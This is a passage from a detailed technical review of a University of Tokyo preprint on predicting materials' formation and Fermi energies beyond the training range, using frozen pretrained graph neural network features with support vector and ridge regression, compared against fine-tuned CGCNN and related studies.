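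f(**x**) = b + Σᵢ βᵢ exp(−g‖**x** − **x**ᵢ‖²)

The expression ‖**x** − **x**ᵢ‖ is the distance between the vectors of the new material and training material i. The exponential is their similarity, which is 1 if the vectors are identical and falls towards 0 as the distance between them grows. The value of g sets how quickly the similarity falls, so a larger g gives a narrower kernel. Material i raises the prediction if its weight βᵢ is positive and lowers it if βᵢ is negative.

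Training balances a smooth function against small errors, and two settings, ε (epsilon) and C, control this balance. Errors smaller than ε don't count, and materials with errors that small get a weight of zero. Above ε, the penalty grows in proportion to the error rather than to its square, as it does in ridge regression, so a single badly fitting material has less influence. C determines how much errors count relative to smoothness and limits each weight βᵢ to between −C and C.

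### Training settings

Sugiura and Mizoguchi tried values of C from 10 to 1,000 in five steps, and values of ε from 0 to 0.06 in steps of 0.02. They compared the combinations by four-fold cross-validation:

1. Divide the training data into four parts.
2. Train on three parts and predict the fourth.
3. Repeat until each part has served once as the fourth, so that every material has a prediction from a model that did not train on it.
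4. Calculate the RMSE of all these predictions, and keep the C and ε that give the lowest value.

This leaves four models with the chosen settings, each trained on a different three-quarters of the data. The final prediction for a test material is the average of their four predictions. The search takes little compute because the networks are frozen, so each crystal passes through them only once and every regression model can use the same stored vectors.

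For the alloys, the researchers split the data for cross-validation at random. The cross-validation therefore selected the settings that worked best on familiar materials, which may not be the best settings for extreme alloys. Choosing the settings this way keeps the test fair, because the researchers did not tune the model on the materials it would later have to predict.

The preprint doesn't give values for the kernel width g or the ridge penalty λ. Without g, it is harder to judge how far the SVR model can continue a trend.

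For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the pretrained CGCNN on the same data. They used three-quarters of the training data to adjust the weights and the rest to decide when to stop. They trained the network on 32 materials at a time, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001. They halved that rate whenever the validation error had not improved for two passes through the data, and stopped after five passes without improvement. The comparison was between one fine-tuned network and a method that uses three networks and averages four regression models.

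### How far can each model continue a trend?

The two regression models behave very differently far from their training data. Suppose there is only one feature, x, and the true relationship is y = x. The training set has two examples, (−1, −1) and (1, 1).

Ridge regression with a negligible penalty learns the line y = x and continues it indefinitely. With λ = 0.1, the slope would be 2 / 2.1 ≈ 0.95, so the prediction at x = 10 would be about 9.5 instead of 10.

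A Gaussian-kernel model that fits both examples exactly places a positive bump at x = 1 and a negative one at x = −1:

f(x) = [exp(−g(x − 1)²) − exp(−g(x + 1)²)] / [1 − exp(−4g)]

The table compares its predictions with those of ridge regression and a decision tree. The tree splits the data at x = 0 and predicts 1 for every x above 0.

| x | True value | Ridge, negligible penalty | Gaussian, g = 0.01 | Gaussian, g = 1 | Tree |
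|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.94 | 0.37 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 2.77 | 0.02 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 3.74 | 0.00 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 1 |

With the wide kernel (g = 0.01), the model continues the trend well at first. Its predictions reach a maximum of about 4.35 near x = 7, more than four times the highest training value, and then fall towards zero. With the narrow kernel (g = 1), the predictions start falling almost immediately, and at x = 2 the model does worse than the tree. Far enough from the training data, all the similarities in the SVR formula approach zero, leaving only the constant b, which is zero in this symmetrical example.

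The choice of C also matters. For the wide kernel, the two bumps are so broad that they nearly cancel, and an exact fit needs weights of about 25.5 and −25.5. If C were 10, the weights could only reach 10 and −10. The model would predict 0.39 at x = 1 and 0.76 at x = 2, so it would fit the training data poorly and also fail to extrapolate. With thousands of training materials, the fit can be spread across many weights, so the same limit on C need not apply.

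By default, SVR software commonly sets g to 1 / (number of features × their variance). In the two-point example, that gives g = 1, the narrow kernel. With many features, each scaled to a variance of 1, two training materials at a typical distance would have a similarity of about 0.14 (e⁻²), and two materials at twice that distance would have a similarity of about 0.0003 (e⁻⁸). If Sugiura and Mizoguchi kept this default, their model could continue trends only for materials whose vectors were fairly close to the training data.

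They acknowledge this limit in their methods section, saying that SVR can still extrapolate to some extent if the new material is not too far from the training data. Elsewhere in the preprint, they describe both regression models as naturally extending trends, without mentioning distance. That unqualified description fits ridge regression but not SVR with a Gaussian kernel.

SVR's prediction depends on the distance between vectors, not between property values. An alloy can have a formation energy well above the training range while its vector is close to those of the training alloys. This corresponds to x = 2 in the example, where a wide Gaussian kernel works almost as well as a straight line. If the alloy's vector is also very different, SVR will predict a value close to b, however extreme the true energy.

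SVR's limit on extrapolation can sometimes be an advantage. Ridge regression has no such limit, so it can predict values that are far too high or low for a crystal with a few unusual features. This may be why Sugiura and Mizoguchi found SVR more robust to outliers and used it for their main results, even though ridge regression can continue a trend indefinitely.

### Earlier work with pretrained networks

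Researchers were reusing pretrained models on small materials datasets well before 2026. Japan's National Institute for Materials Science (NIMS, 2019) announced a method by Yamada, Liu and colleagues for predicting how well polymers conduct heat. With only 19 measured examples, they reused the feature-extracting parts of existing models, including models that predict polymers' glass transition temperatures and small molecules' heat capacities. The resulting model could make predictions for polymers very different from those 19.

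The most direct forerunner is a study from Mizoguchi's own group, *Lightweight and high-precision materials property prediction using pre-trained Graph Neural Networks* (Nishio, Shibata and Mizoguchi, 2024). It examined graphene surfaces with defects, for which large datasets take a lot of computation to produce. Its approach was about as accurate as training a GNN from scratch and learned much faster. Sugiura and Mizoguchi followed this study in their choice of networks and in averaging the atom vectors. They mainly added systematic tests of the approach on unfamiliar structures and extreme property values.

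Other researchers have fine-tuned pretrained networks instead of freezing them. Devi (2024), in *Optimal pre-train/fine-tune strategies for accurate material property predictions*, transferred GNNs between seven datasets of 941 to 132,752 examples each. The fine-tuned networks consistently outperformed networks trained from scratch. Pretraining on several properties at once worked even better on some datasets, especially one of two-dimensional materials that was unlike any of the pretraining data. These results support pretraining, but they don't show that freezing a network is better than fine-tuning all of it, because fine-tuning can also work on unfamiliar materials.

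Researchers have also combined features from pretrained GNNs with conventional descriptions of a material's chemistry. *Combining feature-based approaches with graph neural networks and symbolic regression* (2025) introduced MatterVial, a software package for doing this. In several cases, the combination was more accurate than the individual GNNs.

More recent networks can also provide frozen features. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) tested two of them, ORB-v3 and UMA-S, with XGBoost as the predictor. For formation energy, ORB-v3 features needed 2,000 training materials to score within 0.05 of their full-data level, and UMA-S features needed 1,000. Features based only on chemical composition needed 5,000. For the band gap, an electronic property, features from both networks needed 7,000 materials, and composition features needed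 20,000. Frozen features can therefore reduce the training data needed, but these figures don't measure extrapolation to extreme values.

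## How accurate were the predictions?

The Tokyo method made smaller errors than fine-tuned CGCNN in every test that Sugiura and Mizoguchi report. For formation energy, the difference was modest on familiar materials and new crystal structures, but much larger on extreme values. For the Fermi energy, the other property they tested, the method's RMSE was 8% to 18% lower than CGCNN's.

### The layered compounds

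The group built its 9,024 compounds by inserting atoms into 188 layered host compounds, as described in *Band structure database of layered intercalation compounds with various intercalant atoms* (Kawaguchi, Shibata and Mizoguchi, 2024). Nearly all the hosts came from the Materials Project and were limited to substances that experimenters had reported. The hosts fall into seven types. One is graphite, which appears with five arrangements of inserted atoms. Others combine two elements in a 2:1 ratio, as in molybdenum disulfide, or in equal numbers. The last type consists of carbides and nitrides.

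The researchers then replaced the inserted atom in each compound with each of 48 elements. They chose elements that form ions easily and so might sit between the layers, but left out the lanthanides and actinides. Most of the resulting compounds are probably hypothetical. For example, the dataset pairs graphite with each of the 48 elements, whether or not anyone has made the compound.

Common DFT approximations handle the weak attraction between layers poorly, so Kawaguchi and colleagues first compared five corrections for it on seven graphite compounds with known layer spacings. The correction they chose reproduced the spacings to within 0.9% on average. They used the same settings for the whole dataset, so differences between calculation methods don't affect a model trained on it.

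### Four tests on the layered compounds

Sugiura and Mizoguchi divided the compounds into training and test sets in four ways.

| Test | Compounds in the test set |
|---|---|
| Random | A random fifth of the compounds |
| Unseen hosts | All compounds from about a fifth of the 139 host groups |
| Extreme values | Every compound with a formation energy of 0.1 eV per atom or more, or of −1.7 or less |
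| Both together | Every compound from any host group with at least one member at 0.4 or more, or at −2.6 or less |

The unseen-host test involves only structural extrapolation, because the energies of the test compounds stay within the training range. The extreme-value test uses hosts that appear in the training data, so it involves only property extrapolation.

The combined test moves all of a host's compounds into the test set if even one has an energy outside the thresholds. For example, if 47 of a host's 48 compounds have energies between −1 and 0.3 eV per atom and one is at 0.45, all 48 go into the test set, although the training data may cover the energies of the other 47. For an unknown share of the test set, therefore, only the host is new. The wider thresholds were probably needed to keep enough groups for training. If a single compound above 0.1 or below −1.7 eV per atom had been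 enough to remove a whole group, too few might have been left.

The results, in eV per atom except for R², were:

| Test | RMSE, Tokyo method | RMSE, CGCNN | Reduction | R², Tokyo method | R², CGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.055 | 0.063 | 13% | 0.995 | 0.993 |
| Unseen hosts | 0.099 | 0.120 | 18% | 0.969 | 0.955 |
| Extreme values | 0.205 | 0.378 | 46% | 0.975 | 0.914 |
| Both together | 0.199 | 0.308 | 35% | 0.966 | 0.918 |

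The Tokyo method's error is slightly lower on the combined test than on extreme values alone, although the combined test is supposed to be the hardest. The two tests use different thresholds, and the combined one includes compounds with ordinary energies, so their errors are not comparable, and the lower error doesn't mean that new hosts made the task easier. Each test used the same compounds for both models, so comparing the two columns within a test is fair.

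Testing on unseen hosts increased the Tokyo method's relative advantage only slightly. Its error was 1.8 times as large as on the random test, and CGCNN's was 1.9 times as large, so most of the 18% advantage was already present on the random test. The result also depends on which hosts were in the test set, which contained a fifth of the 139 groups, or about 28. The researchers report only one division of the data, so the range of scores across different divisions is unknown. With another 28 groups, the gap of 0.021 eV per atom might have been noticeably wider or narrower.

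The two methods did differ on extreme values, where the Tokyo method's error was 3.7 times as large as on the random test and CGCNN's was 6 times as large. The Tokyo method also had a lower mean absolute error (0.150, compared with 0.281 for CGCNN), so a few very bad predictions can't explain the difference. Ridge regression on the same pretrained features did somewhat worse than SVR, mainly on the combined test, but like SVR, it predicted energies outside the training range.

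These scores combine results from both ends of the energy scale, so predictions could be good at one end and poor at the other without the scores showing it. A chemist looking for stable compounds would mostly care about the end below −1.7 eV per atom.

### How badly did CGCNN do on the layered compounds?

CGCNN achieved an R² of 0.914 on extreme layered compounds, meaning its total squared error was less than a tenth of that from guessing the test set's average energy every time. This result is hard to reconcile with Sugiura and Mizoguchi's statement in their abstract that machine learning "fails catastrophically" outside its training data.

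However, the way the researchers built this test makes a high R² easy to reach. The test compounds lie in two groups at least 1.8 eV per atom apart, one below −1.7 and the other above 0.1. That gap makes the spread of the true values very large, which raises R². From the RMSE and R² in the table, the standard deviation of the test energies works out as

0.378 / √(1 − 0.914) ≈ 1.29 eV per atom

The corresponding figure for the unseen-host test is only about 0.57.

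A made-up case shows what this does to the score. Let half of the test compounds have an energy of −2.1 and the other half 0.5, which gives a standard deviation of 1.3. Now take a model that can't predict anything outside its training range, but can tell which end each compound belongs to. It predicts −1.7 for the first half and 0.1 for the second. Every prediction is wrong by 0.4, and R² is

1 − 0.4² / 1.3² ≈ 0.91

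CGCNN had an RMSE of 0.378 and an R² of 0.914. The researchers described its predictions as clustering near the boundaries of the training range. It apparently distinguished very stable compounds from very unstable ones, but underestimated how extreme they were. This is a failure for anyone who needs the size of the energy, though "catastrophic" is too strong.

The Tokyo method roughly halved the error, but it too was much less accurate outside the training range, with an RMSE of 0.205 compared with 0.055 for compounds within that range.

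### The alloy test

CGCNN did far worse on the alloys. The training set for the 2018-to-2021 alloy test has 2,261 alloys, with formation energies from −1.090 to 1.575 eV per atom. The 5,539 test alloys range from −0.953 to 4.416 eV per atom. They exceed the training range only at the high end, so the test does not measure accuracy for alloys more stable than any in the training data.

Sugiura and Mizoguchi split their results at 1.575 eV per atom. They label the alloys below this value "interpolation", but the label refers only to energy, and some of these alloys may still have structures unlike those in the training data.

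The table gives RMSE in eV per atom. The Tokyo researchers also trained Matminer-SVR for comparison. It uses SVR too, but takes its features from Matminer, a software library that calculates them with hand-designed formulas. The last two rows are from Li and colleagues, who did not report separate scores above and below this energy.

| Model | All test alloys | In range | Out of range | R², all test alloys |
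|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo method | 0.296 | 0.151 | 0.881 | 0.873 |
| Matminer-SVR | 0.702 | 0.240 | 2.262 | 0.284 |
| Fine-tuned CGCNN | 0.876 | 0.332 | 2.778 | −0.112 |
| XGBoost | 0.537 | – | – | 0.582 |
| ALIGNN | 0.747 | – | – | 0.194 |

The 68% comes from the out-of-range column:

(2.778 − 0.881) / 2.778 = 1.897 / 2.778 ≈ 0.683

The same calculation gives 55% for the alloys in range and 66% for all the test alloys. Once in their discussion, the researchers pair the overall error of 0.296 with the 68% instead of the correct 66%.

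Both models were much less accurate outside the training range. CGCNN's error was 8.4 times as large out of range as in range, and the Tokyo method's was 5.8 times as large. Sugiura and Mizoguchi acknowledge that the scatter grows for highly unstable alloys, but say that the predictions still follow the right trend up to 4.416 eV per atom and rank the alloys by stability. They support this with a plot but don't give a rank correlation, which would measure how well the predicted order matched the true one.

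CGCNN's predictions on this test reached a maximum of around 2 eV per atom, and for most of the extreme alloys they were far lower. The model seems to have distinguished the extreme layered compounds from the rest but predicted values that were not extreme enough. It mostly failed to distinguish the extreme alloys.

### How strong was the CGCNN baseline?

A percentage reduction depends on the model one compares with, and CGCNN was a weak opponent here. Its R² of −0.112 means that it did worse overall than a model that always predicted the average energy of the test alloys. The RMSE of that constant guess follows from any row of the table. For the Tokyo method's row, it is

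0.296 / √(1 − 0.873) ≈ 0.83 eV per atom

which is lower than CGCNN's 0.876.

Nobody would know the test average in advance, so it is fairer to consider a model that always predicts the average of the *training* alloys. Li and colleagues give enough information to estimate how it would do. The standard deviation of the formation energies is 0.313 for the 2,261 training alloys and 0.751 for all 7,800 alloys. Combined with 0.83 for the test alloys, these figures imply that the test average lies about 0.47 eV per atom away from the training average. The constant guess would then have an RMSE of about

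√(0.83² + 0.47²) ≈ 0.95

Fine-tuning a pretrained neural network on more than a thousand alloys therefore gave an error only about 8% lower than ignoring the structures altogether.

CGCNN also predicted ordinary alloys poorly. Its in-range error was 0.332, larger than the 0.313 error from guessing the average for every training alloy. This comparison is rough because the in-range test alloys may vary more than the training alloys. But the Tokyo method's error was only 0.151 and Matminer-SVR's was 0.240, so the structures contained much more usable information than CGCNN extracted.

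None of this changes the Tokyo method's own error of 0.881, but it does mean that the 68% figure compares the method with a network that had learned little from the alloy data, rather than with the best alternative.

### How many alloys does the 68% rest on?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't state how many test alloys lie above 1.575 eV per atom, but their three error figures for each model are enough to work it out. The squared RMSE for all the alloys is a weighted average of the squared RMSEs of the two parts. If a share *p* of the alloys is out of range, then

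overall² = p × out² + (1 − p) × in²

and therefore

p = (overall² − in²) / (out² − in²)

For the Tokyo method,

p = (0.296² − 0.151²) / (0.881² − 0.151²) = 0.0648 / 0.7534 ≈ 0.086

The figures for CGCNN and Matminer-SVR also give 8.6% as the share of test alloys that are out of range, or about 480 of 5,539. This agreement shows that the table's three rows are consistent with each other.

These 480 alloys account for about 87% of CGCNN's total squared error and 76% of the Tokyo method's. A model that improved only on the other 91% of the alloys would lower its overall RMSE only slightly.

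The 480 out-of-range alloys are probably not independent tests. The high-energy alloys that ALIGNN predicted badly mostly had similar structures. If the out-of-range alloys are largely the same alloys, a model that gets the general trend right for one kind of distorted structure would do well on hundreds of them. The 68% may then reflect success with one family of structures more than with extreme energies in general.

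The share also puts a limit on how far the Tokyo method can have beaten XGBoost, the best earlier method, on these alloys. XGBoost's overall RMSE was 0.537. Even if it had predicted every in-range alloy perfectly, so that all of its squared error came from the out-of-range alloys, its RMSE on them would have been

0.537 / √0.086 ≈ 1.83

Out-of-range RMSE was at most 52% lower than that of XGBoost, the strongest earlier model (0.881 compared with 1.83). The actual reduction was smaller because XGBoost certainly made some errors in range. If those errors were about as large as Matminer-SVR's, XGBoost's out-of-range RMSE would have been about 1.65, and the reduction would be 47%, which is still large.

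### The effect of choosing test cases by their true values

The out-of-range alloys are those with high true energies. Selecting test cases by their true energies makes any cautious model look worse, even one that predicts well.

When a model can't distinguish between certain materials, it minimises its squared error by predicting the average of their true values. For example, if it can't distinguish between four alloys with true energies of 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0 eV per atom, a good model predicts the average, 0.8, for all four. A model that predicts 1.2 for all four is too high on average.

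| RMSE | Predicts 0.8 | Predicts 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All four alloys | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| The three at 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The one at 2.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 |

On the alloy above 1.575, the second model's error is a third lower than the first's. But its error on the ordinary alloys is twice as large, and it is the worse model overall. It has no more information than the first model and simply predicts higher values.

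So a model can have a lower error on cases chosen for their high energies because it has better information or because it tends to predict high. The in-range scores help to distinguish the two. If the Tokyo method had only been guessing higher than CGCNN, it should have done worse on the alloys below 1.575, as the second model does in the example, but its error there was 55% lower. It was more accurate both above and below 1.575, which is good evidence that it had learned something about the structures that CGCNN had not.

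CGCNN's error of nearly 2.8 eV per atom was also too large to justify as a cautious prediction from ambiguous input. The Tokyo method got within about 0.9 eV per atom of the true values using the same structures and training alloys, so the structures can't have been that ambiguous. The selection effect may inflate the 68% reduction in error somewhat, but it can't account for most of it.

In the layered-compound test, the researchers also selected the training data by true value, which made accurate prediction harder in a second way. For example, a group of compounds with similar input features might have energies spread evenly from −0.1 to 0.3 eV per atom. The threshold at 0.1 puts the upper half, with an average of 0.2, in the test set. The lower half stays in the training set and has an average of 0, so the model learns to predict 0 for this kind of compound. Its predictions for the test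 compounds are then too low by 0.2 on average. Without the cut, the model would have learned to predict 0.1, and the average error would have been 0.1.

This handicap affects both the Tokyo method and CGCNN, and probably accounts for part of the 0.205 and the 0.378. Someone using the method in practice may not face it as much. The known materials in a database stop at some energy because of what researchers happened to study, not because someone removed everything above a cutoff. The alloy test is closer to practice, since its training range is whatever the 2018 release contained.

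### Fermi energy

The researchers repeated the four layered-compound tests with a second property, the Fermi energy, which is roughly the energy of the highest occupied electron states in a crystal. Fermi energy is different enough from formation energy that success in predicting one does not guarantee success in predicting the other.

Chemists can't always compare Fermi energies from DFT directly between two materials. A calculation for an endlessly repeating crystal has no natural zero point for the energy of an electron, so the program sets one by convention. The values are still suitable for testing a model.

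The table shows RMSE in eV, not eV per atom, so the numbers are not comparable with those for formation energy.

| Test | Tokyo method (SVR) | Same features with ridge regression | CGCNN | Reduction, SVR against CGCNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.352 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 8% |
| Unseen hosts | 0.502 | 0.575 | 0.613 | 18% |
| Extreme values | 1.269 | 1.229 | 1.517 | 16% |
| Both together | 1.200 | 1.258 | 1.330 | 10% |

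Sugiura and Mizoguchi's method had the lower error of the two in every Fermi energy test, as it did for formation energy, and they say the two patterns match. But its gain was smaller on extreme values (16%, compared with 46% for formation energy) and on the combined test (10%, compared with 35%). The method also helped slightly more with new hosts than with extreme values, the reverse of the formation energy result.

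The Tokyo method compares better with CGCNN on mean absolute error (MAE) than on RMSE. On extreme values, its MAE was 0.641 eV against CGCNN's 1.043 eV, a reduction of 39%. On the combined test, it was 0.612 eV against 0.755 eV, a reduction of 19%. The difference between the 39% reduction in MAE and the 16% reduction in RMSE means that the method improved most predictions considerably but still made some very large errors, which count for much more in the RMSE.

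The RMSE here is twice the MAE, which is a sign that a few errors were very large. A hypothetical test set in which 95% of the predictions are wrong by 0.4 eV and the other 5% by 5.4 eV would have an MAE of 0.65 eV and an RMSE of 1.27 eV, very close to the real figures. The true errors are surely more varied, but a user who read only the MAE would expect errors of about 0.6 eV and could occasionally find one several times that size. On the extreme formation energies of the same layered compounds, the RMSE was only 1.4 times the MAE, so very large errors were less of a problem there.

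Ridge regression had the lowest error of the three models on extreme Fermi energies, at 1.229 eV, or 19% below CGCNN. But it was worse than CGCNN on the random test, which is roughly what one would expect from a straight-line model. Its lead over SVR, which had an error of 1.269 eV, is small, and dividing the compounds differently could reverse it. SVR was better on the other three tests, so it is unclear from these results which regression model to use for a new property.

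## What accounts for the improvement?

The pretrained features clearly matter, because the method did much worse without them. It is less clear whether keeping those features fixed while a separate model learns the property helps, which is the idea behind the name "decoupled transfer learning". The fine-tuned CGCNN that Sugiura and Mizoguchi used for comparison differed from their method in several other ways, and they did not test these differences separately.

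The University of Tokyo researchers attribute the improvement to pretrained features that capture structural knowledge and a simple regressor that extends trends beyond the training range. They say training both together distorts the features and keeps the outputs within that range.

### Testing the parts separately

The best evidence that the pretrained features help is the comparison with Matminer-SVR, which uses the same kind of regressor with hand-designed features. On the alloys beyond the training range, the error was 61% lower with the pretrained features.

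Sugiura and Mizoguchi also take this test as evidence for simple regressors, because Matminer-SVR did better than fine-tuned CGCNN. But the two models differ in their features as well as their regressors, so the comparison can't show which difference mattered. The gap between them is also fairly small, at 19%.

Ridge regression on the pretrained features also predicted alloy energies far above the training range, though its errors were slightly larger than SVR's in most tests. The Gaussian kernel is therefore not essential, and a weighted sum of the features is enough to continue the trend. Neural networks that predict a number usually end in a weighted sum too, so if ridge regression extrapolates and a fine-tuned network doesn't, the difference must come from the features that reach that last step or from how training set the weights.

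The researchers also tried SVR with features from one or two networks instead of three. With one network, SVR was already reasonably accurate on the random test of layered compounds, but on the combined test and the alloys, it did better with three networks than with one or two.

One of these single-network versions used only CGCNN's features. It is the closest match to the fine-tuned CGCNN, since both start from the same kind of pretrained network. The closer its accuracy on the extreme alloys was to the full method's, rather than to fine-tuned CGCNN's, the less of the 68% the extra networks would explain. The preprint plots this version's predictions but discusses them only as evidence for combining networks.

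### How fair was the comparison with CGCNN?

The Tokyo method had several advantages over the baseline that have nothing to do with keeping the features fixed.

| | Tokyo method | Fine-tuned CGCNN |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained networks | 3 | 1 |
| Final models averaged | 4 | 1 |
| Training data used to fit the weights | All of it, across the four models | Three-quarters |
| Settings compared | About 20 | One reported |

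Averaging four models probably accounts for little of the improvement. If the errors of four CGCNN models were independent, averaging their predictions would halve the RMSE from 2.778 to 1.389, still well above the Tokyo method's 0.881. In practice the gain would be much smaller, because CGCNN's predictions for the extreme alloys were nearly all too low, and averaging can't remove an error that all the models share.

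The choice of network may matter more. Sugiura and Mizoguchi gave their regressor features from DimeNet++ but fine-tuned only CGCNN, which was already less accurate than DimeNet++ at predicting the adsorption energies used for pretraining. The difference was larger for the forces on atoms. On familiar molecules and surfaces, Chanussot and colleagues found that CGCNN's force error was only 15% lower than the error from always guessing the median, while DimeNet++'s was 45% lower. A network that predicts forces well may be better suited to distorted alloys.

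The fine-tuning may also have gone badly. Even on alloys within the training range of energies, CGCNN's error was more than twice the Tokyo method's. A limit on the network's outputs can't explain this, because the correct answers were inside the limit. The two methods were almost equally accurate on the random test of layered compounds, where CGCNN had about 5,400 structures to learn from, compared with about 1,700 for the alloys.

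With so few alloys, each pass through the data updated the weights only 53 times, and training stopped after five passes without improvement. A different learning rate or a longer wait before stopping might have produced a better baseline.

Alternatively, CGCNN may have learned the 2018 alloys well but failed on the new structures in the 2021 release. Its error on the quarter of the 2018 alloys held back during training would help distinguish these explanations, but the preprint's results table doesn't include it.

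### Two missing experiments

The Tokyo method differs from the baseline in whether the features stay fixed and in what makes the final prediction. Separating the effects of these two differences requires testing four combinations, and the preprint reports two.

| | Simple regressor | Neural output layers |
|---|---|---|
| Features kept fixed | Tokyo method | Not reported |
| Features fine-tuned | Not reported | CGCNN baseline |

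Training neural output layers on fixed features would show whether the regressor has to be simple. If this version extrapolated as well as SVR, keeping the features fixed would be enough, and either regressor could be used. If its predictions stayed near the training range, the neural output layers would be what prevented extrapolation.

Fitting SVR to features from the fine-tuned CGCNN would show whether fine-tuning had damaged them. If SVR did much worse with these features than with CGCNN's original ones, that would support the claim that joint training damages the features. Similar results would mean that the features were still good and that the problem was in CGCNN's output layers.

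Both experiments should use the same pretrained network throughout. They would need only the networks and data that the researchers already had.

### Had the networks seen the alloys before?

Sugiura and Mizoguchi state that the pretrained networks had "never encountered these specific materials". That claim is too strong, because the Open Catalyst surfaces came from the same database as the alloys. Chanussot and colleagues chose from 11,451 crystals that had formation energies of zero or below and were at most 0.1 eV per atom less stable than the best mixture of competing phases, and many ordinary alloys meet both conditions.

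The data given to the networks would also have included more than the outermost atoms of such an alloy. Each slab was at least 7 ångströms deep, and the atoms below the surface kept their positions from the bulk crystal.

The overlap would be easy to measure. According to the dataset's documentation page, fairchem's *Open Catalyst 2020 (OC20)*, a file released with the data gives the Materials Project identifier of the crystal each surface comes from. Someone with the list of test alloys could match the identifiers and repeat the test without the shared alloys.

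Any overlap probably had a limited effect. The method was pretrained on adsorption energies, not the formation energies it later had to predict, and the fine-tuned CGCNN had been pretrained on the same dataset. Overlap might have helped the Tokyo method against Matminer-SVR on the more stable alloys, but not on the extreme ones.

### How fine-tuning can distort features

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) independently supports the idea that joint training spoils pretrained features. It compares fine-tuning with "linear probing", which keeps the pretrained network fixed and trains only a linear output layer. Ridge regression on fixed features is one version of linear probing.

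Their proof covers networks with two linear layers, and a made-up example illustrates it. Suppose a property y depends on two characteristics of a material, x₁ and x₂, with y = 3x₁ + 4x₂. Pretraining has already produced a perfect feature, z = 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂, so y always equals 5z. The only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and y = 3.

Linear probing has to find one number, the output weight, which must be 5 because 5 × 0.6 = 3. The formula is then also correct for materials with other values of x₂, although the training data contained no such materials.

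Fine-tuning, in very small steps, goes differently:

1. The output weight starts at zero. Training increases it to bring the prediction closer to 3.
2. Increasing the feature's weight on x₁ also brings the prediction closer to 3, so training raises that weight above 0.6.
3. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 0.8. Changing it would make no difference to the training error, because x₂ is zero.
4. Training ends when the output weight times the weight on x₁ equals 3. This happens at about 1.68 × 1.78.
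5. The network now computes y = 3x₁ + 1.34x₂, since 1.68 × 0.8 ≈ 1.34.

The fine-tuned network fits the training example perfectly, but for a material with x₁ = x₂ = 1 it predicts 4.34 instead of 7. Stopping earlier would not help, because the output weight rises steadily from 0 to 1.68 and is closest to 5 at the end.

As a remedy, Kumar and colleagues proposed training the output layer first and then fine-tuning the whole network. In the example, fine-tuning would start with an output weight of 5 and zero training error, so it would change nothing. If the pretrained feature were slightly wrong, fine-tuning could still correct it without first having to build up the output weight.

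They tested all three approaches on image classification, using ten test sets that differed from the training images. For instance, they trained one network on sketches and then tested it on photographs and paintings.

| Method | Average accuracy, familiar images | Average accuracy, unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| Output layer first, then fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

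Linear probing was better than fine-tuning on eight of the ten unfamiliar sets. The two exceptions were designed to resemble the training images closely. Early stopping did not close the gap, even when the researchers used the unfamiliar images to decide when to stop. The result depends on good pretrained features, and fine-tuning could do better with a weaker pretrained network.

This theory fits CGCNN's large underestimates of the extreme alloys' energies, since most of those alloys have unfamiliar structures. It doesn't fit the results on familiar materials, where fine-tuning should have the advantage because it can adapt the features to the task. CGCNN was slightly less accurate than the Tokyo method even on the random test of layered compounds. Something else must have contributed, perhaps the two extra networks or the fine-tuning settings.

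The argument also assumes that the output layer starts from random or zero weights, and Sugiura and Mizoguchi don't say how they initialised that layer in CGCNN. They could easily have trained the baseline's output layer first, before fine-tuning the rest of the network. If that had removed most of the gap, they would be right about what goes wrong in fine-tuning, but a separate regressor would be only one of several ways to fix it.

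### Can end-to-end training extrapolate?

A network can keep much of what it learned in pretraining even if all its weights change. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Task Fine-Tuning Enables Robust Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Atomistic Models*, did this by continuing the pretraining task during fine-tuning. Their network, DPA-3.1-3M, had learned to predict energies and forces from 31 datasets. They attached a second output for the new property and trained everything together to minimise

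total loss = loss on the new property + λ × loss on energies and forces

λ sets the weight of the old task. Training now penalizes features that fit the new property but no longer predict energies and forces well.

The main test used eight properties of small organic molecules. For each property, Zhang and colleagues held out the 10% of molecules with the rarest values, which are mostly the extremes. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with training the same network from scratch.

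| Method | Ordinary values | Extreme values |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | +17.8% | +5.6% |
| Pretrained network kept fixed, new output trained | −37% | +7.8% |
| Multi-task fine-tuning | +17.3% | +17.1% |

Multi-task fine-tuning helped almost as much with extreme values as with ordinary ones, even though it trains features and prediction together, which Sugiura and Mizoguchi say prevents extrapolation. Good extrapolation therefore doesn't require separating the two, though separating them may be enough to achieve it.

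The test of the fixed network is also close to one of the experiments missing from the Tokyo preprint, but it used molecules instead of crystals. On average, the fixed network did only slightly better than standard fine-tuning on extreme values and much worse on ordinary ones, but the results differed widely between properties. It had the lowest error of the three methods on extreme dipole moments, while its error on extreme heat capacities was about 50% higher than with standard fine-tuning.

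Zhang and colleagues also looked at how fine-tuning changed the features. In the pretrained network, atoms of different elements had clearly separate vectors. After standard fine-tuning, the vectors for nitrogen and oxygen began to mix. With multi-task fine-tuning, the vectors for most elements stayed separate.

The researchers then measured how far the features had moved from their pretrained values when the network learned to predict one electronic property. Standard fine-tuning moved them by 3.75 for ordinary molecules and 6.54 for extreme ones. Multi-task fine-tuning moved them by 1.49 and 1.97.

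This is good evidence that fine-tuning can damage features that describe atoms. But the details differ from the account by Kumar and colleagues, who predicted that features would change *more* for familiar examples and found a small difference in that direction on images. The two groups measured change differently, so their results don't directly contradict each other. Still, the exact mechanism in networks for molecules and crystals is unsettled.

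The gains were smaller on crystals. Averaged over six tests, five of them on unfamiliar materials, the multi-task version's error was about 16% lower than standard fine-tuning's for refractive index, 4% lower for shear modulus (a measure of stiffness) and 3% lower for the formation energy of perovskites. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last two properties are so close to the energies and forces used in pretraining that the features needed little change. Formation energy is also the main property in the Tokyo tests, but the pretraining there used adsorption energies, so fine-tuning may have had to change the features more.

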